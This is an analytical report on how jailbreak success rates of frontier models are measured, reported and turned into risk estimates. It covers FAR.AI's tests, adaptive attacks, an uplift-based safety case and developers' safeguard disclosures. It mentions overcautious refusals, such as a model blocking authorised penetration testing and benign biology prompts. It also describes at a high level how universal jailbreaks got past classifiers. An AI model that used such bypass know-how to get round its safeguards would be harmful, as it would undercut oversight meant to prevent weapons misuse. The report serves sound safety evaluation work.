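Finding no jailbreak for the whole system doesn't show which part of it stopped the attacks. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's API blocked a plain request before the model generated anything. Fable 5's API blocked every such request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most of them in biology and cyber but less than 3% in chemistry, where the model itself must have refused nearly all the rest.

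These figures show that FAR.AI learned little about how Fable 5 would behave if somebody got past the filter. They don't show what stopped the 1,500 attacks, because they are for requests without a jailbreak. All four APIs blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests, which may be the main reason the random search found nothing in biology even on the weaker models.

A system that blocked every message would also have no universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI did not test how often the four models refused harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 block a lot. It says it expects the model to block even penetration testing, which security professionals do every day with their clients' permission, until the company has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. Refusing legitimate work is therefore part of the reason no universal jailbreak was found in cyber.

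Such blocking can also stop a model from answering many benign prompts, and the share it answers can change. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests models with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026 and 57% in early November. A developer who relaxes a filter in this way can't assume that an earlier finding of no jailbreaks still holds.

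### Attackers who adapt

All 1,500 attacks were static, which Timm and colleagues define as not learning from the target. A prompt rewritten by another model is static if that model never sees the target's answers, and so is a conversation in which the attacker sends the same follow-up whatever the reply. They left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks work best against the models where static ones stop making progress.

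Failing a static test like this one is hard to excuse, since the techniques are public and have known defences. A pass is much weaker as evidence of safety, because a developer can train a model against the common techniques. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences which held standard attacks to near-zero success rates later failed against attacks designed for them.

In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), researchers ran four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success. Both models stopped nearly all the static attacks that tried to disguise a request, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. FAR.AI's zeros for these two models are consistent with this pattern, because its test left out the attacks that still worked.

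GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AISI's experts developed one in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. Even so, six hours at an assumed $200 an hour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200 bound that FAR.AI gives for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That bound applies to only one way of searching, and an attacker could use a cheaper one.

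The same has happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is the head of FAR.AI.

A developer can also get a zero because it has already made fixes against the attack it is measuring, as OpenAI did with the best jailbreak from its automated search, described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. The jailbreak clearly worked on the model, so the zero after the fixes is good evidence that they stop this attack. But AISI expected more red-teaming to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already found.

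FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, but Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a security company, worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These results can both be right, because a jailbreak may work on a few requests without coming close to 75% of the requests in a whole domain, and Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 between the two tests. Hall's figures come from a company with a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks, but they at least suggest that the number of "working" jailbreaks can fall a long way between two models that both score zero on FAR.AI's test.

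Companies can also search their customers' traffic for jailbreaks. After the dispute over the apparent jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can only find what the company's monitoring can detect, and a jailbreak that hides a request from the filters may also hide it from the monitoring.

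### How much should a zero change one's mind?

There are good reasons to expect, before any test, that a model has a universal jailbreak. Davies reported that by 2025 AISI's team had found one for every frontier model it had examined, although the work was getting much harder. OpenAI writes that any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and that it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

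Suppose somebody is 95% sure that a model has a universal jailbreak and thinks a static test would miss it half the time. If the test finds none, they should lower their estimate to about 90% (own calculation). If the test would miss it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 66%. How much a null result should lower the estimate therefore depends on the test's chance of finding a jailbreak that exists, and that chance is probably low for a static test of a well-protected model.

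FAR.AI's zeros are better evidence about how much effort a jailbreak takes. They show that an attacker can't break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol just by trying a thousand combinations of public techniques, whereas anyone with the toolkit could break Grok 4.5 that way. That should stop many people with little skill and patience, but it is much weaker evidence that a skilled person with a week to spare would fail.

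Human attackers' results on newer models are a useful check. In a public jailbreaking competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded even once. But even the hardest model to jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, was jailbroken in 0.3% of attempts. These successes need not be universal jailbreaks, so the same model could have a success rate above zero here and no universal jailbreaks in a test like FAR.AI's.

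### What FAR.AI claims for its ranking

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they left out adaptive attacks and models working as agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They also note that their costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The announcement adds that FAR.AI held some attacks back, and that a model with no universal jailbreaks "is not certified secure".

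FAR.AI ran the first stage on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning and on the other two models at a high level. If more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues believe, this put the two best models at a disadvantage and made their zeros harder to achieve.

They also claim that the ranking doesn't depend on their choice of settings. They recalculated the costs with first tests of up to 30 requests and cut-offs for passing that test from 10% to 85%. Grok's median cost ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. Separately, they varied the number of requests needed to confirm a jailbreak from 21 to 441, and the costs rose roughly in proportion. At every setting, Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini came next, while the costs for the other two models had only a lower bound.

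The dollar amounts deserve little weight. Fewer jailbreaks meet a stricter definition of "universal", yet in this model raising the threshold makes one cheaper to find, because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer requests.

The order of the models is more reliable. The random and the expert-chosen attacks both produced it, and the judge missed about the same share of successes for Gemini (24.7%) as for Grok 4.3 (23.0%). But all the recalculations use the same attacks, requests and verdicts, so they can't show whether a different kind of attack would produce the same order. Adaptive attackers might find one of the top two models much easier to jailbreak than the other.

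The result also describes the model only at the time of testing. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. It now repeats its tests regularly, because model cards describe the safeguards only as they were at launch. Most of the models it followed from early October to early November changed little. If a test finds no jailbreak in July, that result may well still hold in December, but confirming it would require a new test.

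## How does a success rate become a claim about risk?

A jailbreak success rate describes the results of a test, so to draw a conclusion about harm from it in a safety case, a developer must also estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and what they could do with the answers. Clymer and colleagues show one way of doing this in their example safety case, written for an imaginary developer whose model could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

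### From effort to expected harm

The developer wants to show that the model does not raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold, T, such as an expected amount of damage per year. The argument rests on three claims:

- the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm;
- on that route, the safeguards and the developer's responses to new jailbreaks keep the risk below T;
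- the safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second claim. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The model counts only projects on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

Specialists first write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers past the safeguards, using any prompts and taking the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer adds the delay that each ban would have caused instead of actually banning the testers. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

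The safety case therefore starts from the effort an attacker needs, not from a success rate. A rate can be converted into effort under some strong assumptions. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 200 attempts per request on average. Sending them by hand, at 72 seconds each, takes four hours (own calculation).

An *uplift model* then turns effort into expected harm. The yearly risk is

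R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of projects that novices start each year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that a project of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with T.

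Safeguards change p(t) by slowing novices down. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a total time E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the novice gets just as far as with an unguarded model, but later.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't benefit from more than three requests a day, so Q is 3. They leave the number of projects, the damage and the curves to experts on the threat, so the values below are invented. Without safeguards, 90 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds four hours, or half a working day, to each request, the same 90 requests take 75 days. That is 2.5 times as long, so a novice who spends 60 days gets only as far as they would in 24 days with an unguarded model.

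| Time a novice will spend | Share of projects | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 150 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

Suppose novices start ten projects a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $13 million a year without the model, $250 million with the unguarded model and $45 million with the safeguarded one. This means the safeguarded model adds $32 million a year. If T is $50 million, the developer can release the safeguarded model (own calculation).

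The formula needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If each request took three days of evasion, a novice with 150 days would make only as much progress as in 15 days with an unguarded model, and would do worse than without the model. A real novice would stop using it, so the developer should use the higher of the chances of success with and without the model.

After release, red-teamers keep attacking the system and also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and the developer feeds their findings into the uplift model. If the model predicts that the risk will pass T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass T, because novices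 still needed time to finish their projects.

### Are the testers like the attackers?

The effort estimate is cautious only if red-teamers are at least as good at jailbreaking as novices and try at least as hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them more for finding more risk, and exclude anyone with shares in the company. The red-teamers also have an advantage over real attackers, because the grader tells them whether each answer is good enough. A novice might discover that an answer is wrong only when an experiment fails.

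These precautions account well for attackers' skill and motivation, but less well for their number. A few dozen testers may be better than the average novice and still miss a jailbreak that one of a million customers finds by luck. Clymer and colleagues accept that safeguards can weaken as more people attack them, and suggest a public bug bounty to widen the search. Testers also can't break the law to get new accounts, so experts have to estimate how much time a criminal would save by doing so.

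The safety case doesn't cover well-funded groups unless the developer can show separately that the model wouldn't help them, which is hard to show for a model that can do expert work.

### Where the other numbers come from

Time is a rough measure of effort, as the range of expert-hours figures for different models showed. The developer must also extend the curves beyond what the testers achieved. If testers fulfilled ten requests, the developer can only guess how much effort the ninetieth would take. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because this extrapolation is difficult.

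They list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of the assumptions are that the AI model affects risk only by changing how much time a project takes, and that the number of projects is fixed. In the example above, if there were 16 projects a year instead of ten, which no jailbreak test would reveal, the uplift would rise from $32 million to $51 million, just over the threshold (own calculation).

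*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how an analyst might estimate such numbers from historical cases, expert opinion and forecasts. In its scenario, an AI system lets an extra 10% of people with a science degree make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (own calculation). According to the same analysis, experts disagree widely about how seriously to take lone attackers. If they disagree tenfold about the number of attackers, the final estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, however precisely the developer has measured the jailbreak success rate.

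Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still generally better than having no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs and shows how the result changes with them. They point out that making every input pessimistic would lead the model to raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit, so pessimistic inputs are not a complete solution.

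Experiments with people could replace some of the guesses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should use such experiments to measure uplift directly. They can estimate how the model affects people's performance on a task, but not how many people would want to carry out that task.

### Shared jailbreaks and late responses

In the worked example, every novice spends four hours on every request. A working jailbreak copied from a website would save that time. If every novice had one, the uplift would rise from $32 million to $237 million, the same as with no safeguards (own calculation).

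Clymer and colleagues have several answers to this. Their red-teamers may copy or buy jailbreaks just as novices can, so the measured effort should already reflect the jailbreaks in circulation. The developer pays for reports of new jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it has discovered. During tests, it also does this after every three fulfilled requests, so that a tester can't use one jailbreak to get through the whole list of requests. These answers are good for public jailbreaks but weaker for one that a small group keeps to itself.

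The three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month to respond starts when it notices the danger, which leaves two months to notice it. Clymer and colleagues don't settle what to do about harms that take only a few requests or a few days, for which a month would be far too long.

Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without bioweapon classifiers for 11 months, which is an example of slow detection. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about. Clymer and colleagues had argued that safeguards would stay in place partly because outsiders were unlikely to be able to remove them, but in this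 case the setting disabled them without any outsider's involvement.

Developers also change safeguards on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology. The hours red-teamers spent before the change measure the effort needed to get past the old filters, so a current safety case needs new measurements.

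### Anthropic's safeguards report for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar argument, without the uplift model, to defend the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

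Anthropic assessed risk by asking whether the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to catastrophic harm. The report has no numerical threshold for risk, and Anthropic wrote that it could not make confident quantitative statements about such harm. Because it expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate.

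In an automated test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 prompts. The new classifiers blocked either the prompt or the response in 99.7% of cases. Anthropic had excluded techniques so complicated that even a model without safeguards couldn't answer. The new classifiers also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

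This comparison is evidence that the new system was at least as robust against old attacks, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. The human red-teaming results also came from tests of earlier classifiers, and Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed versions were smaller, had a lower target for false positives and might be less robust.

The classifiers blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of items on two general tests of hazardous biology knowledge. Anthropic didn't regard this as a failure, since neither test includes the questions most relevant to its threat model. The classifiers blocked 100% of prompts from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning.

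In a public challenge, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic concluded that universal jailbreaks took substantial effort from skilled people. The 50-hour average covers only the four who succeeded, so it understates how long a typical participant would have needed. It may still overstate the work an attacker must do, since an attacker can wait for someone else to find a jailbreak.

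The jailbroken answers also contained less detail. Averaged over the eight questions, they scored about 69% as high as answers from a model without safeguards (own calculation), though on one question they scored slightly higher. Anthropic noted that participants had little reason to seek more detail, since they moved on as soon as an answer passed. Its later bug bounty and other red-teaming found several more jailbreaks, most of which gave much poorer answers than a model without safeguards. The company said it had effective fixes for them.

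To test rapid response, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier prompts, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate on the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, although putting it into production could take days. False positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

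The test is realistic in that the later prompts were new to the classifier. But the developer already had the earlier prompts, and developers cannot train a classifier on jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial to test whether novices could use a jailbreak that an expert had developed. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did not do statistically significantly better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than both.

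This trial is the most direct evidence in the report because it measures help to a person rather than the success of a prompt. But it had only eight people per group. With groups that small, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one and a half standard deviations (own calculation), so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic warned against applying the result to all jailbreaks. That warning is more important given the later finding that stronger Claude models keep most of their ability when jailbroken.

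From this, Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. The public version of the report doesn't show how it calculated this. Even at that rate, a novice could have access on up to nine to 18 days of a 90-day project. At the three requests a day that Clymer and colleagues assume, that would allow 27 to 54 answers (own calculation), and Anthropic's own threat model involves "dozens" of requests. The real number would probably be lower, because the novice would have to find each new jailbreak quickly and put up with gaps in the advice. Much of Anthropic's argument therefore depends on jailbroken answers being poor, as well as on jailbreaks being rare.

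### Risk reports and monitoring since 2025

Since February 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have taken over the role of the safeguards report. The first one described the added risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In the August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk to "low" because it had discovered the gap in safeguards on the contractor platforms. This revision did not require a change in any jailbreak success rate.

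Anthropic had also changed how it looked for jailbreaks. In 2025, it relied on slower, more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks in use. By February 2026, it had given this search lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, up from $26,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part in the bounty programme. A bounty finds jailbreaks that people are willing to sell to the company, but an attacker who wants to use one has no reason to report it.

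Monitoring still catches some misuse. In September, Anthropic (2026) described cases it had disrupted since the previous December, including attempts at biological misuse. Only one case, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities, concerned its Fable or Mythos models. That is only mildly reassuring about those models, because monitoring can miss misuse.

Anthropic (2026) has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of risk reports. The Trust had not used this power for the August report when The Next Web covered its release.

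### One jailbreak for every request

The average success rate can be low even when one attack works on most requests, as in the earlier example of one working template in 200. If a developer tries each of M attacks once on every request in a set, and a share s of all attempts succeed, the best attack could succeed on a share of the requests as high as M × s, or on all of them if M × s is at least 1.

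Anthropic's 99.7% has the same limitation. If the 10,000 prompts came from applying 400 techniques to each of the 25 questions, about 30 prompts got through, and a single technique that worked on every question would account for 25 of them (own calculation). Nothing in the report suggests that this happened, but the percentage is consistent with it. The average alone could exclude a technique that works on 75% of the questions only if the jailbreak success rate were below 0.19%.

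In the uplift model's worked example, novices spend four hours on every request. If they instead spent 50 hours, the winners' average in Anthropic's challenge, finding one jailbreak they could then use freely, the uplift would rise from $32 million to about $190 million (own calculation, with straight lines between the points in the table). It would rise because spending six working days once hardly matters to someone who will spend months on a project.

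Anthropic could reply that the jailbreaks in its challenge were not so easy to reuse. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth. If every new request took that long, the safeguards would slow a novice down almost as much as in the original example. This reply is reasonable for those jailbreaks and classifiers, but it doesn't apply to every system. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had flagged. A developer has to measure how much work it takes to reuse a jailbreak, because an average success rate doesn't show this.

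### What a rate can support

A success rate is good evidence about known attacks. If 99.7% of prompts made with public techniques fail, somebody who copies one from a forum will probably fail too. This is directly relevant to the threat Anthropic considered most likely, a novice using a public jailbreak. The evidence becomes outdated when someone posts a new technique, so the developer has to keep adding new techniques to the test.

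Rates are also useful for comparing versions. The share of old attacks blocked rose from 93.1% to 98.3%, so the share getting through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. A rise in the share getting through would have been a clear warning. Replaying the same attacks after a developer loosens a filter can show whether old jailbreaks work again.

Finally, a rate can support a claim about how long unskilled attackers need. If attempts are independent and attackers send them by hand, cutting the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the average time per request from four hours to 40. In the worked example, even novices willing to spend 150 days would then get no useful help, and the uplift would fall to zero (own calculation). Novices who have a program that sends the prompts, or who know someone with a working jailbreak, would not need those 40 hours.

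## What do developers publish now, and what must they publish?

A success rate can support a safety case only if the developer publishes the conditions under which it was measured. The table lists four results, described earlier, that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 about their own models. "Not given" means the sentence containing the figure omits the detail, though the full system card may include it.

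| Model | Result | Attack | Attacker's budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests | OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests | Not given | 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.6 | Attacker completed 10.0% of cybersecurity tasks, then none after fixes | Best jailbreak from an automated search | More than 700,000 GPU hours for the search | 83.0% with blocking switched off |
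| Claude Fable 5 | New classifier blocked over 99% of "cases" | One known jailbreak technique | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% of attempts succeeded, in 13 of 40 scenarios | Prompt injection by Gray Swan's program | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.45% of attempts for Claude Mythos 5 |

The four rows use different units (requests, tasks, "cases" and attempts), so readers can't use them to rank the models. Only the Opus 5 row gives the number of attempts the attacker had at each task, and it concerns prompt injection. It still shows that a developer can publish the number of scenarios, the number of attempts allowed and two different counts without giving attackers anything useful.

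### What 91.5% can tell a reader

The share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell by about four-fifths, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests beside the figure, but there must have been at least 59 to produce both percentages, if both models faced the same requests and each request counted once. Even with only 59, two equally resistant models would show a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests (own calculation), so luck is an unlikely explanation.

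The remaining 8.5% is harder to interpret. A response that isn't a refusal may be useless to an attacker, and may even be what the developer wanted. OpenAI describes Astra as better than its predecessor both at "safely completing unsafe requests" and at avoiding needless refusals. If the judge counted safe, partial answers as failures to refuse, the share of harmful answers is below 8.5%.

Repeated attempts, however, raise the success rate. If the 8.5% is the chance of success on a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker could get past the refusals on up to 36% of requests within five attempts (own calculation).

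OpenAI attributes the figure to new refusal training, so it probably leaves out the classifiers and later detection, and the rate for the whole product is probably lower.

OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming. That comparison overstates Astra's improvement if OpenAI picked requests that the older model had handled badly.

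### Fourteen ability scores and no jailbreak rate

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable public model, gives results for 14 capability tests but no jailbreak success rate. It refers readers to the system card for safety results.

The page has fairly careful notes on the ability scores. According to these notes, the safeguards were on for Anthropic's recent models unless marked otherwise, and each model ran at its highest available effort. The notes also include a warning that each company's score on one cybersecurity test comes from different tasks. A jailbreak rate needs similar notes, which would take up no more space.

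The missing rate matters because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Readers of the announcement and the product page learn a lot about what the model can do, but not how often an attacker gets past the safeguards.

Some of the ability scores help with one part of a safety case. Anthropic gives scores for Mythos 5.2, but not Fable 5.2, on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. The two models share the same underlying model, so the Mythos scores are a rough guide to what somebody could get from Fable after completely defeating its safeguards. Mythos scored 89.6% on one of the cybersecurity tests, which involves rediscovering known software flaws.

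The product page also shows that testers who use the API may be testing a different system from those who use Anthropic's own applications. In most of those applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests that the safeguards flag, and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. API customers must set up this fallback themselves. Anyone who publishes a rate for "Fable 5.2" should therefore state how the testers accessed the model and which fallback they used.

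The system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is much more detailed than either page. It has separate sections on cybersecurity, safeguards and prompt injection. It also includes both a METR report on the model's capabilities and tests by the UK's AISI, which appear in the part on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends).

### Claims in words

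Developers also describe safeguards without giving a number. Anthropic wrote in its system card of 9 June 2026 that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. By 1 July, Poireault had reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls and that Fable 5 had returned with a classifier to block the technique. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, as described earlier, so the episode doesn't prove the June statement wrong. But "extremely difficult" is too vague to test against what happened.

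The card for Fable 5.1, published in September, makes a narrower claim. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of the five levels on its draft severity scale. The claim would still hold if less serious jailbreaks existed, and it depends on how hard Anthropic and others looked for critical ones. Comparing it with the June claim doesn't show whether the safeguards improved.

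System cards can also change after publication. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had named the wrong model, and a setting it had misreported for one test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, expanding its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, a jailbreak test with no successes does not establish that a model will resist jailbreaks in other settings. Both companies published logs of these changes, which is good practice, and anyone who quotes a figure from a card should give the date of the version used.

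### One report for several models

Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports, separately from its model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

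That report dates from November 2025 and follows version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company published version 3.1 in April 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro results should not be used as evidence about Gemini 4, a newer model that may have different safeguards.

A single report may not be enough even for one generation of models. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic quoted in the same article worried that Google might not publish separate results for versions it had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. Gemini 4 comes in at least two versions, Neon and Carbon. Gray Swan's 5.7% jailbreak rate for chemical weapons requests is for Neon, and Carbon's rate could be higher or lower.

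xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its safety tests under malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Customers can run Grok 4.20 in two modes, one of which uses a single agent. A jailbreak that fails against a single agent might work when several agents divide up a task, so a success rate needs to name the mode.

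The Grok 4.20 card is also outdated evidence about xAI's later models. A low rate on xAI's fixed templates for Grok 4.20 would not have predicted the hundreds of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5, because both the model and the attacks were different.

### How complete were the reports in 2025?

The most systematic check of what developers leave out is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It uses STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemistry and biology tests, to assess how three companies reported each such test of their models. The reports were the system cards for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 and the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. The paper excludes red-teaming, so its findings are not about jailbreak success rates.

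For most tests, two of the three researchers independently decided whether the report satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

The best-reported test in the o3 card, on laboratory protocols, at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items. Another test in the same card satisfied 8 of 22. The best-reported test for Claude Opus 4 satisfied 11 of 23, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 5 of 19.

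The companies could have closed much of the gap by copying each other. Sixteen of the 23 items were satisfied at least partly in at least one report, and eight of those were satisfied fully. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test that all three companies used, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included.

An omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and might have been level on the others. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

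OpenAI used an easier version of the same virology test, in which the model chooses one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. On the harder version, where the model has to find every correct answer, the test's creators later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A jailbreak test with too small an attack budget can hide a difference between two models, as the easier virology test did.

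Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or complicated planning.

All three reports lacked the same seven items, including an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, and a clear statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion.

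The last of these omissions still causes complaints. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, but wants to know what number would have reached it. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can't tell how close 15 days came to changing the decision. A jailbreak success rate has the same problem if the developer never says what rate would have delayed the release.

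The three researchers who did the review also helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they accept that others might score some items differently. Because they chose companies that were already among the most open, a typical report in 2025 was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the scores may understate what the same companies publish now.

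### Why developers leave details out

In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, Fortune reported, it considered the model "not a frontier model". Lower capability alone doesn't show that a jailbreak test is unnecessary, because a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's decision is reasonable if the weaker model adds no new danger.

Anthropic instead attributes the lack of comparable severity figures to the industry having no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The company published its draft scale partly to provide one. A common scale would make reports of single jailbreaks easier to compare, but developers don't need one to say how many requests they tested.

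Security is a stronger reason for omitting details. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out examples and methods because these could help attackers, have commercial value or end up in the training data of later models. These are the researchers' guesses, not the companies' explanations. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is redacted and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

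Security concerns can justify withholding successful prompts, the exact wording of dangerous requests and the details of a filter. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a test had 200 requests and ten attempts at each, or that the judge missed a fifth of real successes. Security and commercial secrecy are therefore equally weak reasons to withhold such numbers.

### What the law requires

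California, the European Union and New York have adopted reporting rules for developers of the most capable models. None of these rules sets a standard jailbreak test or specifically requires developers to publish an attack success rate.

| Rule | Must jailbreak results be reported? | Who receives them? | When? | Does the public see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In summary, if they are part of the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The public | Before or at release | Yes, with redactions |
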